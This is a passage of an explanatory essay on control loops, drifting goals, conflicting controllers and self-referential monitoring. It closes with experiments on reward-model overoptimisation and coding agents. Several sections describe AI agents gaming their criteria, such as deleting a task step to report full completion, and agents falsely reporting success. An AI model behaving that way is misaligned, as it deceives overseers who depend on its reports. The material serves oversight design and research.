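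An alert threshold is also a reference value, and software often sets it automatically. Azure Monitor, Microsoft's cloud monitoring service, can set "dynamic thresholds" by learning a metric's normal range, and it raises an alert when the metric leaves that range. Redmondmag (2026) reported that Microsoft had extended dynamic thresholds to alerts based on searches of log data.

According to Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds*, the service calculates the limits from the last 10 days of data. The same page warns that "slow behavior changes probably won't trigger an alert".

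A simplified version shows why. Suppose a service answers requests in 200 milliseconds, and an alert sounds if the response time exceeds its average over the last 10 days by 40 milliseconds. If the response time grows by 2 milliseconds a day, it is always about 10 milliseconds above that average, so the alert never sounds. After 90 days, the response time is 380 milliseconds. It would reach a fixed limit of 240 milliseconds on day 20. Only growth faster than about 8 milliseconds a day sets off the alert. Microsoft's method is more elaborate, but Microsoft warns of the same weakness.

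Sudden failures can also distort learned thresholds. Microsoft's *Generally available* (2022) acknowledges that long service problems could affect the thresholds for a long time afterwards. It announces a feature that recognises prolonged outages and removes them from the training data, so that they don't become part of the normal range. A slow decline is harder to exclude because somebody would first have to recognise it as a problem.

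Unlike the desk's quality standard, an alert threshold affects the speed of the service only indirectly, through the engineers' repairs. If they repair only what sets off an alert, a higher threshold leads to fewer repairs, and the resulting slowdown raises the threshold again.

### Agents that can edit their own criteria

An AI agent that is allowed to rewrite its own task list can also close a gap in either of Kim's two ways. Suppose a support agent plans to check an account, correct the invoice, refund the overpayment and confirm the result with the customer. The customer doesn't answer, so the agent deletes the last step as unnecessary and records three tasks out of three complete. Deleting the step is sometimes sensible, for instance if the customer had asked for no further contact, but the completion rate is 100 per cent whether or not it was sensible.

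In the worked model, such an agent has a very small *a*, because it can revise a criterion in seconds, while improving the work may take much longer. If *a* is a quarter of *b*, four-fifths of any steady loss becomes lasting decline, and the gap is a fifth of what it would be under a fixed goal. The comparison assumes that the agent tends to move its criteria towards what it has already achieved. The later experiments on goal drift in language-model agents address whether it does.

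An agent can drift in the same way without a numerical target. If it judges each draft against the previous one, small losses can add up to a large one even though no single comparison looks bad. Keeping the owner's original instructions where the agent can read but not change them would give it a fixed reference to compare each draft with.

### Drifting and stale reference values

A reference value has drifted if it has changed although its purpose hasn't, and it is stale if it hasn't been updated for new circumstances. If the company changes its refund policy but not its quality standard, the desk will go on approving replies that explain the old policy. The plan that an automated process applied in the AWS outage of October 2025 was also stale.

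The error can be small whether a reference value has drifted or become stale, but the value's history can help tell the two apart. If a standard has fallen from 80 to 70, its owners can check whether each reduction followed a change in what customers needed or only a fall in the scores. If it hasn't changed in two years, they can check what else has changed in that time. Frequent updates prevent staleness, but they contribute to drift when they are based on the same performance that is being judged against the standard.

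Ordinary fluctuations make the check harder. If the desk's weekly average varies by 3 points either way, a standard that falls by 0.2 points a week takes 15 weeks to fall 3 points, which is as far as quality might move in one week. The Systems Thinker's *Drifting Goals* describes how such fluctuations can mask schedule pressure. In its account, a rush lowers the quality of the work and adds pressure to lower the quality goal. Lowering the goal closes the gap between the two and removes the reason to restore either.

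### The case for references that adapt

Fixed reference values also fail when normal activity varies over time. A web shop may get ten times as many visitors on a Monday morning as on a Sunday night, so a single limit would either trigger an alarm every Monday or miss a serious fault on Sunday. Microsoft, quoted in Petri's *Azure Monitor Adds Dynamic Thresholds to Detect Log Anomalies Without Manual Limits*, uses this argument for learned limits, which can follow hourly, daily and weekly patterns and adapt as systems change. People who receive too many false alarms may also start to ignore them.

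A fixed goal can also be out of reach. Barlas and Yasarcan (2007), in *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, simulated an improvement programme in which staff lose motivation if the official goal looks unattainable in the time left. Performance started at 100, and the programme had 200 days. In the fullest version of the model, a goal of 400 produced lasting improvement, while a goal of 450 produced a partial recovery and then a collapse. With a goal of 600, performance stagnated until the staff gave up. When managers started with a goal of 900 but adjusted it to the recent trend, performance reached about 500 in the same 200 days. These results depend on assumed motivation curves that the researchers didn't fit to a real organisation. The motivation effect also doesn't apply to a rewriting program, though it may apply to the people who maintain it.

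Even that adaptive policy never sets the goal below present performance plus a minimum improvement. But this lower limit depends on present performance, so it would fall if performance fell.

The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* accepts that lowering a goal is sometimes wise, and says "the key challenge" is to distinguish legitimate adjustment from erosion. Asking what the reference value adapts to helps distinguish them. If the desk allows longer waiting times because more tickets arrive, it is adapting to customer demand, but if it does so because last month's waits were longer, it is adapting to its own performance. Only the second adjustment creates the eroding-goals loop. The distinction is less clear when poor replies bring customers back, because the desk's own failures then increase the number of tickets.

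### Three safeguards and what they cost

A slower outer loop, in which somebody reviews the standard at longer intervals, gives the daily controller a stable standard to work to. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends starting with initial service level objectives, which are target values for measures such as response time, and a process for refining them. Slowing the outer loop only delays the drift. With *a* = 52 weeks in the worked model, the desk still loses about 2 points a year. The reviewers also need evidence from outside the loop, and an outdated standard stays in force until they revise it.

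An external anchor ties the standard to something the desk's performance can't change. Google's *Service Level Objectives* advises teams to start from what users care about rather than base a target on current performance. The support desk could keep a few hundred replies that experienced staff rated in the first year, and regularly compare the program's scores for those replies with the staff's ratings.

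The anchor need not fix the standard completely. When Barlas and Yasarcan gave an official goal half the weight and past performance the other half, the working goal sank at first, then recovered, raising performance to the official goal. Their simulated staff also estimated the continuing loss and made up for it. The support-desk model has no such compensation, so quality settles at 76 with half the weight on a fixed standard of 80, and at 60 with a tenth of the weight. Any positive weight stops the endless fall, but a weak anchor stops it very late. Anchors also cost money to maintain, since staff have to rate new examples when products or policies change, and an anchor that nobody renews goes out of date.

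The company can also require a recorded reason for each change to the standard, and sound an alarm when the standard has moved too far. In the worked model, an alarm for a total fall of 3 points would go off after about 17 weeks, though the error would look normal throughout. Recording reasons takes staff time and slows down urgent changes. It is impractical for a threshold that changes every hour, where it makes more sense to record changes to the rule that generates the threshold. A written reason can also be a rationalisation. The Systems Thinker notes that people under daily pressure may persuade themselves that a goal needed correcting, or that the old standard will return once everything settles down. Reading a year's reasons together, alongside the original standard, makes a series of temporary exceptions easier to spot.

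## Theory: control loops that undermine one another

A controller with a correct reference value can still fail if a second controller acts on the same system. Suppose a room has a heater set to 22°C and an air conditioner set to 20°C. Each setting is sensible on its own. Both controllers use integral action, so each keeps raising its output for as long as its error lasts.

### One room with two set points

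Let *T* be the room temperature, *h* the heating and *c* the cooling, and let both controllers have the same gain *k*. Then:

rate of change of *h* = *k*(22 − *T*)

rate of change of *c* = *k*(*T* − 20)

rate of change of *h* − *c* = *k*(42 − 2*T*)

The temperature can stay constant only if the net heat, *h* − *c*, stays constant, and by the third line that happens only at 21°C. At that temperature the first two lines both equal *k*, so heating and cooling rise at the same rate and cancel out. Åström and Murray's proof that integral action removes a steady error doesn't apply here, because it requires the control signals to be constant as well.

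The temperature display reads a steady 21°C while the two controllers conflict. Each has a constant error of one degree, which few people would notice, and the waste shows up only on the energy meter. Suppose the room needs 1 kW of heat at 21°C, each machine can supply 5 kW, and *k* is 0.1 kW per hour for each degree of error. If only the heater is running at the start, it reaches its limit after 40 hours, when the air conditioner is at 4 kW. The two machines are then moving 9 kW of heat to give the room a net 1 kW. The conflict ends there because the heater is stuck at full power, and the air conditioner alone controls the temperature and brings it down to 20°C.

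In *Split parallel control*, Forsman, Adlouni and Skogestad (2025) simulated two integral controllers acting on one variable, with set points of 50 and 52. The variable stayed at 51 until one controller's output reached zero, then moved to the other controller's set point. They explain that the process industry uses this arrangement deliberately. In their example, a house has hot-water heating set to 23°C and more expensive electric heating set to 22°C. While hot water can keep the house at 23°C, the electric heating stays off. On a very cold day, the hot water reaches its limit, the temperature falls to 22°C, and the electric heating takes over.

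That works because both machines heat, so the disagreement pushes the expensive one's output to zero. A heater and an air conditioner instead push each other towards full power. Swapping their set points solves this, because both outputs then fall to zero between 20°C and 22°C. On the automation blog ISA Interchange, Brian Hrankowsky similarly recommends a small band in which neither heating nor cooling acts. However, the temperature can then vary within the band.

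Two controllers can conflict even when they have the same set point. The textbook chapter *Interaction* simulates two motors that turn one shaft, with identical integral controllers and one target speed. A brief measurement error in one controller permanently shifts the load between the motors, and that controller's motor ends up braking against the other, although the shaft still turns at the right speed. The chapter's remedy is to keep only one integrator and divide its output between the motors.

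### Relative gain

Two loops can also interfere when they have different measurements. Suppose two adjoining rooms have a heater and a thermostat each, and the door between them is open. One unit of extra heat from either heater warms its own room by 1 degree and the other by 0.9. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the changes in heating, the changes in temperature are:

*y*₁ = *u*₁ + 0.9*u*₂

*y*₂ = 0.9*u*₁ + *u*₂

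Bristol (1966) proposed a way to measure such coupling in *On a new measure of interaction for multivariable process control*. The relative gain is the effect of an input on its own output when the other loop is off, divided by the same effect when the other loop is on and holding its output perfectly constant. With the second loop off, one unit of *u*₁ warms the first room by 1 degree. With it on, *y*₂ must be zero, so *u*₂ = −0.9*u*₁, and the first room warms by only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 degrees. The relative gain is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. Turning on the second loop therefore cuts the first loop's effective gain to about a fifth. To warm the first room by 1 degree and leave the second unchanged, the first heater must rise by about 5.3 units and the second must fall by about 4.7.

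If an engineer tunes the first room's loop while the second room's is off, the first will be sluggish once the second is on. She could compensate by raising the first controller's gain about fivefold. But if the second loop later fails, or its heater reaches a limit, the first loop's effective gain rises by the same factor. The first loop then becomes unstable unless its gain margin, the factor by which the gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable, is more than 5.3. In university lecture slides, de Prada treats this change in one loop's gain when another is switched between automatic and manual as the main characteristic of interaction.

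Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, advise pairing inputs with outputs so that the relative gains are close to 1. Relative gains above about 5 to 10 indicate a system that is fundamentally hard to control, partly because small changes in the system affect control so much. In the two rooms, if the first heater's effect on its own room fell by 19 per cent, from 1 to 0.81, both heaters would warm the rooms in the same proportion, and no controller could set the two temperatures independently.

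A negative relative gain is worse, because closing one loop reverses the effect of the other. This could happen with the support desk's cost and waiting-time loops. Suppose that cutting a minute from each session saves £1,000 a week, but the waiting-time loop then starts extra agents costing £800. The net saving is £200, and the relative gain is 5. If the extra agents cost £1,200 instead, each minute cut adds £200 to spending. The cost loop responds to the overspending by cutting more, until sessions reach their minimum length, while the waiting time stays on target.

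Good readings also don't prove that the loops are connected sensibly. Skogestad and Postlethwaite imagine that they have offices in Britain and Norway, and that each adjusts his own heating according to the temperature in the other's office. With careful tuning this absurd arrangement can work, because the two controllers together form a hidden feedback loop. But neither room has a working thermostat of its own, so a single failure leaves both without temperature control.

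Relative gain measures only two-way coupling, so it misses one-way effects between loops. In another of the book's examples, the first input changes the second output five times as much as it changes the first, while the second input has no effect on the first output. The relative gain is 1, the ideal value, yet a change in the first set point still disturbs the second output badly unless the second loop is about five times faster.

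### How delay turns mild coupling into oscillation

Suppose someone partly closes the door, so that the coupling falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Both controllers now adjust their heaters every ten minutes, using readings that are ten minutes old, and each removes 80 per cent of the error in its reading. For a single loop that removes a fraction *g* each time, the error *e* after round *n* follows

*e*(*n* + 1) = *e*(*n*) − *g* × *e*(*n* − 1).

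The error swings above and below zero. The swings shrink if *g* is less than 1 and grow if it is greater than 1. Each loop running alone has a *g* of 0.8, so it settles. But if both rooms are equally cold, both controllers act at once, and each room receives its own 80 per cent correction plus another 24 per cent from the room next door. This raises *g* to 1.04, and the swings slowly grow.

Each controller calculates its correction as if it were alone, and the delay hides the other's contribution until both have acted again. If the second controller instead removes only 8 per cent of its error each round, the strongest combined correction is about 81 per cent, and the swings die out. Most of the first heater's effect then appears in the second room's readings before the second controller has done much.

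When two identical loops control the same variable, their gains add, so Forsman and colleagues recommend a gain margin of at least 2 for each. They also simulated loops with a margin of only 1.31. With set points of 50 and 52, one controller soon reached its limit and the oscillation died out, but with the closer set points of 50 and 51, the oscillation continued indefinitely.

Coupling can cause oscillation even without delay if one loop raises the other's output while the other lowers its own in return. For one such system, Skogestad and Postlethwaite calculate a damping ratio, which is below 1 when the outputs oscillate:

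ζ = (τ₁ + τ₂) / (2√(τ₁τ₂)) × 1/√6.

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the loops' response times, and the 6 comes from the strength of the coupling. With equal response times, ζ is about 0.41. It rises to 0.55 if one loop is five times slower than the other, and reaches 1 only if one is about 22 times slower. Separating the time scales therefore works here too, but the owner has to accept a very slow loop.

### Two autoscalers on one service

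Cloud software often uses an autoscaler, a control loop that adjusts computing capacity to demand. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, has a horizontal autoscaler that changes the number of copies of a program. A separate vertical autoscaler changes how much processor time and memory each copy reserves. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the horizontal autoscaler multiplies the current number of copies by the ratio of the measured value to the target value and rounds up.

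The measured value is often utilisation, the processor time a copy uses divided by the time it reserves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service needs 2 processor cores in total and runs as four copies, each reserving 1 core. Utilisation is 50 per cent, which is also the target. The vertical autoscaler then cuts each reservation to 0.6 cores, the half core each copy uses plus a 20 per cent margin. Utilisation rises to 83 per cent, so the horizontal autoscaler raises the number of copies to seven. Each copy now does less work, so the vertical autoscaler cuts the reservations again. The cycle repeats, and the number of copies rises to 12 and then 20, although customers' demand hasn't changed. The growth stops only when the number of copies or the size of the reservation reaches a limit.

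*Known limitations*, in the Kubernetes autoscaler documentation, warns against using the two autoscalers on the same processor or memory metric, but allows using them on different metrics. *Vertical pod autoscaler*, a guide from the software company DataRobot, describes another approach. Its vertical autoscaler sets the reservation only when a copy starts, so the denominator of the utilisation figure stays fixed while that copy runs. New copies can start with a different reservation, so this weakens the feedback but may not remove it.

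Amazon Web Services (AWS) documents a simpler conflict in *How target tracking scaling works*. One scaling policy can remove capacity before another is ready to, and the other may then add it back. A user's question on an AWS forum, *ECS Service auto scaling policy conflict the one to other policy*, describes a similar case. A processor rule added a task when usage rose above 50 per cent, and a memory rule removed it because memory usage was below 30 per cent. Both rules worked as their owner had specified. This is one user's account, so it does not show how common the problem is.

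### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to give each actuator one owner. The *FAQ* for KEDA, another Kubernetes autoscaling project, warns that two autoscalers on one workload will compete, and recommends putting all the scaling rules in a single object. The autoscaler then calculates a number of copies for each rule and uses the highest. Single ownership removes what mobile network researchers call direct conflicts, but not indirect or implicit ones. For example, the support desk's cost and waiting-time loops conflict even though they have separate actuators. Single ownership also requires every other program to go through the owner, which takes time and makes the owner's mistakes matter more.

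Separating the loops' time scales helps when their actuators are different but their effects overlap. Gardener's *Shoot pod autoscaling best practices*, a guide to running Kubernetes clusters, recommends horizontal scaling for short-term changes in load and vertical scaling for longer trends. Where one controller sets another's target, Skogestad and Postlethwaite suggest making the inner loop at least about five times faster. But slowing a loop lets more error accumulate after a disturbance. In a distillation example in *Interaction*, cutting the integral gains to a quarter to reduce the coupling makes this error four times as large as in an uncoupled loop. A slow loop tuned with the fast one running may also stop working if the fast one fails.

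Engineers can set priorities in advance to determine which loop prevails. An industrial heater may normally follow a temperature controller, with a pressure controller taking over when the pressure gets too high. AWS prioritizes availability, so when several target-tracking policies scale the same service, any one of them can add capacity, but AWS removes capacity only when every policy allowed to remove it would do so. The owner may therefore pay for idle machines because a single metric is high. While a loop is overridden, its goal is uncontrolled, and an integral controller in that loop keeps adding up its error unless engineers build in a way to stop it.

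A joint objective replaces the separate targets with one calculation, such as the cheapest combination of agents and session lengths that keeps waiting times acceptable. It can include the trade-off that neither loop measures, but somebody has to decide how much a minute of waiting is worth, and the resulting score is another proxy. It also needs an accurate model. In the rooms with the open door, a coordinator set to warm only the first room increases the heat there by about 5.3 units and reduces it next door by about 4.7. If the first heater is 10 per cent weaker than the model assumes, the first room warms by only 0.47 degrees, and the second, which should have stayed at the same temperature, cools by 0.47. Feedback can correct these errors only after they occur.

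Limits on the rate of change give other loops time to respond. Kubernetes' *KEP-853*, a design document, includes a setting that adds at most one copy every 300 seconds. Growing from one copy to ten at that rate takes 45 minutes, which could be too slow for a sudden rush of customers. Rate limits can prevent oscillation, but they don't resolve a lasting conflict between loops. Halving the speed of both controllers in the room with the heater and air conditioner would only double the time the heater takes to reach its limit, from 40 hours to 80.

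Despite these conflicts, engineers don't put everything under one controller. Skogestad and Postlethwaite say the most important reason is probably the cost of obtaining a good enough model. Another is that if a central coordinator stops, every loop that depends on it loses control, whereas an independent loop can fail and leave the rest running. Grosdidier (1986) also gives fault tolerance as a reason for keeping controllers separate, but warns that ignoring the interactions can cause instability.

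Strong coupling removes much of that advantage, since a failure in one room can destabilise the heating in the other. Engineers can keep some of the advantage by having a coordinator send set points to local controllers that keep running if the coordinator stops. The local controllers then hold the last set points they received, which go out of date if the coordinator stays down.

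## Theory: monitoring that checks reports against other reports

The support desk's dashboard is self-referential because it takes its figures from the agents' closing notes. A dashboard is self-referential when every input to it is a function of the monitored system's reports and none depends on the state of the world in any other way. Let *W* be the state of the world, *R* the reports and *D* the contents of the dashboard. Then *D* = *g*(*R*), where *g* can include averaging, grading, summarising and randomness, but no new observation of *W*.

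Monitoring can fit this definition even when the reports are true. If the support desk's agents are honest and careful, a dashboard built from their closing notes can be quite accurate, but managers can't tell from the dashboard how accurate it is.

An input can be a report even if it comes from a database. If an agent sets a field to "invoice corrected", a dashboard that reads the field is reading the agent's claim. The evidence needed also depends on the question. The invoice itself shows whether the agent changed it, but checking whether the customer got her money back requires the bank's record.

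A report-based check examines only what the system wrote or produced. An outcome-based check measures the state of the world through a channel the system does not write to. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) calls report-based checks in-band and outcome-based checks out-of-band.

### States that produce the same outputs

Control engineers use the concept of observability to determine whether measurements can reveal a system's state. Suppose the state *x* changes over time and produces an output *y* at each step. In the standard definition, which Massiani, Buisson-Fenet and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Observability Analysis for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, set out, two starting states *a* and *b* are indistinguishable up to time *T* if

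*y*ₜ(*a*) = *y*ₜ(*b*) for every *t* from 0 to *T*.

The two states produce the same sequence of outputs, so nobody who sees only the outputs can tell them apart. A system is observable if every pair of different states is distinguishable.

The support agent that corrected the wrong invoice wrote "resolved", just as it would have after correcting the right one. If the closing note is the only output, these two states are indistinguishable. The error may become visible when the customer writes in again, but not if her message gets a new ticket number, because it then looks like a new problem.

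Collecting more of the same data may not help. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese analyse an oscillating particle with its position measured at regular intervals. If the interval is a multiple of half the oscillation period, the measurements contain no information about the particle's speed. Similarly, a pendulum photographed every time it passes its lowest point looks the same as one hanging still, no matter how many photographs are taken. Photographs taken at a different interval would show the difference.

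Real reports also contain random errors, so Massiani and colleagues compare the distributions of outputs instead of single sequences. Suppose the agents write "resolved" on 98 per cent of the tickets they solve and 90 per cent of those they don't. If the share of tickets they solve falls from 80 to 50 per cent, the share marked "resolved" falls from 96.4 to 94 per cent, and a few thousand tickets would be enough to detect the change. If the agents instead write "resolved" on 95 per cent of both solved and unsolved tickets, the dashboard shows 95 per cent whatever the quality of the service, and collecting more tickets would not reveal a change.

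Even in the better case, managers need to know the 98 and 90 per cent figures to infer the share of solved problems, and only an outcome-based check can supply them. The figures can also change when the company changes its model. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The stronger agent's claims to have finished were right 80.7 per cent of the time, and the weaker agent's 44.9 per cent. The weaker agent declared failure 142 times. The stronger one never did, although 64 of its 331 claims of success were false. It solved 290 tasks against the weaker agent's 113, so a manager who switched to it would be right to see an improvement, but the absence of reported failures would not mean that there were none.

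### What processing reports cannot add

A result from information theory limits what any later analysis of the reports can achieve. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the average amount, in bits, by which learning *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. The data-processing inequality, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* proves, covers any chain *X* → *Y* → *Z* in which *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*. A self-referential dashboard is such a chain, *W* → *R* → *D*, so

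*I*(*W*;*D*) ≤ *I*(*W*;*R*).

In words, no amount of grading, averaging or summarising can give the dashboard more information about the world than the reports already contained.

The proof splits the information that *R* and *D* together carry about *W* in two ways:

*I*(*W*;*R*) + *I*(*W*;*D* | *R*) = *I*(*W*;*D*) + *I*(*W*;*R* | *D*).

Anyone who already has the reports learns nothing more about the world from the dashboard, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, and the inequality follows.

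For example, suppose the agents solve half of all problems, and a closing note is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not the problem was solved. Knowing for certain whether a problem was solved would take 1 bit of information, of which the note supplies about 0.53. If a second agent summarises the note and reverses its meaning 10 per cent of the time, the summary is right 82 per cent of the time and supplies about 0.32 bits. A perfect summariser would preserve the 0.53 bits but couldn't add to them.

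The inequality doesn't apply if the second agent has a source of information besides the notes. For example, if it knows from such a source that the billing system was down all Tuesday, it can reject a note describing a correction made that afternoon.

Processing can also be useful without adding information in this sense. The inequality comes from Shannon's theory, which, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. A manager can't read 40,000 lines of log, so a program that picks out the three lines where a refund failed is useful. But the program can't find a failure that left no trace in the log.

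### Signals that show a command and signals that show its effect

A command signal shows that a controller sent an instruction, while a state signal measures what happened afterwards. If a control-room light for a valve shows only the command, its output is *y* = *u*, where *u* is the command. The valve's position doesn't appear in that equation, so after a command to close, the light looks the same whether the valve is closed or stuck open.

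The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* lists the lack of a position indicator for a relief valve among the root causes of the 1979 nuclear accident, and says that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later called for valve position indicators in the control rooms of all licensed reactors (NRC, *Task II.D*).

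Computer networks have the same problem. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes how the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message. This was of little use to application programs, because the receiving computer could fail after the message arrived but before acting on it. The sender needed the receiving application to confirm that it had done what the message asked.

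An AI agent's report that it completed a task can be a command signal if the agent writes it after issuing an instruction, without checking the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses agents that reported tasks as completed when the system's state showed otherwise, and attributes these false reports to claims that nobody had checked against reality. It recommends building in tests or state checks after each action.

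Many signals fall between the two types. When an agent issues a refund, its log shows the request, the payment provider's record shows that the provider accepted it, and the bank statement shows that the money arrived. The provider's record is a state signal for the request but only a command signal for the payment. State signals can also be wrong. A valve's position sensor can stick or have a bias, but it usually fails for different reasons from the command circuit, so a disagreement between them is a useful warning.

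### Consistency and correctness

Comparing reports can test only whether they agree with one another, not whether they match the facts. If two reports contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but both may be wrong even if they agree. For example, when an agent corrects the wrong invoice, its closing note, activity log and shift summary can all agree with one another.

Saltzer and colleagues describe a case at MIT in which every comparison succeeded while files were being damaged. Several local networks were connected by gateways, computers that passed data from one network to the next. Each hop between gateways had a checksum, a number calculated from the data that almost always changes if the data change. Programmers who knew this assumed that the network was reliable, but the checksums didn't protect data while a gateway was storing them. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes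 about once in every million bytes as it copied data internally. The errors got into an operating system's source files, and the owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

Their remedy is an end-to-end check. The receiving computer reads the file back from its own disk and recalculates the checksum, and the transfer counts as complete only if the result matches the original file's checksum. This works because the goal is a faithful copy, so the original is the standard of correctness. If the original contained a mistake, a copy with the same mistake would pass.

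A system that learns from its own output can also stay consistent without being correct. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes an experiment in which a system trained only on evidence it had generated. The system remained internally coherent, but its performance on external tests barely changed. When the experimenters added randomly chosen external checks, its final accuracy was 0.99, about 0.45 higher than with self-training alone.

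### When several checkers share an error

Adding checkers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three checkers misses 20 per cent of false reports. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same false report is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent.

Now suppose that 15 of those 20 percentage points come from a blind spot they share, perhaps because none of them can see which invoice the customer meant. The other 5 points are independent mistakes on the remaining 85 per cent of false reports, where each checker's miss rate is 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9 per cent. The chance that all three miss a false report is then

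0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ ≈ 0.15.

Out of 1,000 false reports, about 150 rather than 8 get past all three checkers. With ten such checkers, about 150 would still get through.

Unanimous approval is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems. If one report in ten is false and the checkers never reject a true one, a report approved by one checker has a 2.2 per cent chance of being false. Approval by three independent checkers would cut that to 0.09 per cent, but with the shared blind spot it is still 1.6 per cent. A fourth check against the customer's account would help far more, even if it also missed 20 per cent of false reports, provided it missed them for unrelated reasons. The share of false reports that pass every check would then fall from 15 per cent to 3 per cent.

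Checkers built on language models share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine model judges were worth about 2.18 independent votes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten were worth 3.51.

### How "reported" becomes "verified"

Repeated summarising can make a claim look better supported without any new measurement. Suppose a support agent writes, "I have reissued the refund, and it should arrive in three days." The shift summary shortens this to "refund reissued, problem resolved". A program that prepares the weekly report compares the summary with the agent's note, finds that they match, and writes "resolution verified against the log". The monthly report then lists the case as a verified resolution, though nobody has looked at the customer's account.

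The shift summary left out the agent's uncertainty, and the weekly report treated two documents with the same origin as two pieces of evidence. Either step could look reasonable on its own. If each document after the note has the 10 per cent error rate from the earlier example, the note is right 90 per cent of the time, the shift summary 82 per cent and the weekly report about 76 per cent. The wording becomes more confident even though each document is less likely to be right than the one before it. The programmers at MIT similarly assumed that a checksum on every hop meant that files arrived intact.

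The company could guard against this by storing each claim with its source and by reserving the word "verified" for claims that somebody has tested with an outcome-based check. It would also need to keep the earlier wording, so that an auditor could trace "verified" back to "should arrive in three days". Park and Choi recommend recording an agent's state only in logs that allow additions but no overwriting, although they did not test this measure separately.

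### When comparing reports is enough

Comparing reports takes little effort and catches many errors. If one note records a refund as £40 and another as £400, somebody has made a mistake, and the company can discover this without phoning the customer. Comparison with an independent copy catches transcription errors, and a second reader often catches the first reader's random mistakes.

Early checks can also reduce the number of retries needed to pass a final check of the outcome. Saltzer and colleagues consider a network that loses one message in a hundred. If a file takes 500 messages and nothing repairs the losses along the way, it arrives complete only about once in 150 attempts. Checking and resending individual messages makes the transfer practical, though the receiving computer still has to check the whole file at the end.

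Some tasks need no outside sensor because success can be judged from the artefact, the thing the agent produced. For example, a program can check whether a list of invoices is in date order from the list alone. In terms of the data-processing inequality, success is then a function of the artefact, so the artefact carries all the information about success. Park and Choi found that a model judge often mistook failures for progress on an open-ended task, but did not on a task of this kind.

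The program has to read the list itself, because an agent's statement that the list is in order is only another report. To check whether the list includes every unpaid invoice, the program also has to consult the billing system.

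## Experiments on agents that game a score or drift from an assigned goal

In theory, optimising a proxy can improve performance on the true goal for a while and then worsen it. An experimenter has to measure both the proxy and the true goal to observe this, so most of the experiments use artificial settings.

### Overoptimising a reward model

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Training favours answers that the reward model scores highly, so its score is a proxy for human judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of excessive optimisation for this proxy in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

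Tracking human judgement throughout the optimisation would have taken too many ratings, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of human raters. They called it the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They could then optimise against one of the proxies and check the gold score at every stage.

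They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The language model itself doesn't change, so this is search at run time. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from the original model's, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With *d* as its square root, the gold score *R* followed

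best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The score starts at zero, rises and then falls. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

In best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence grows slowly with *n*, because it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *n* is about 1,400. It is still 1.16 at 60,000 answers and would return to zero only at about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results with *n* up to 60,000.

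Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score held up better under optimisation. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments didn't produce an explicit law for the amount of data. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters left the gold score's peak at almost the same distance from the original model. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, the remedy that Karwowski and colleagues derived geometrically. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings.

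If the proxy's errors had been only independent normal noise, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They didn't test this interpretation separately.

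The experiment wasn't designed to invite gaming, since the proxies had no deliberately planted flaws. Its main weakness is that the "true", or gold, reward also came from a model. The experiment therefore measured how far small reward models diverge from a large one, and the models' errors may be correlated in ways that don't apply to people. It also left out any difference between the answers that human raters mark as better and what they want, so the gold score could have risen while real quality fell.

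Later researchers found a similar curve in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. A quadratic in *d* fit about as well as the formula, so the curve's rise and fall is better established than its exact equation. GPT-4 judged which answers were better, so the measure of the true goal was again a model.

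### Coding agents and the tests they can see

A model can also move towards a proxy without training. Pan and others (2024) studied in-context reward hacking, in which a model's outputs feed back into its inputs. Coding agents work in such a loop, writing a program, testing it, reading the results and revising it.

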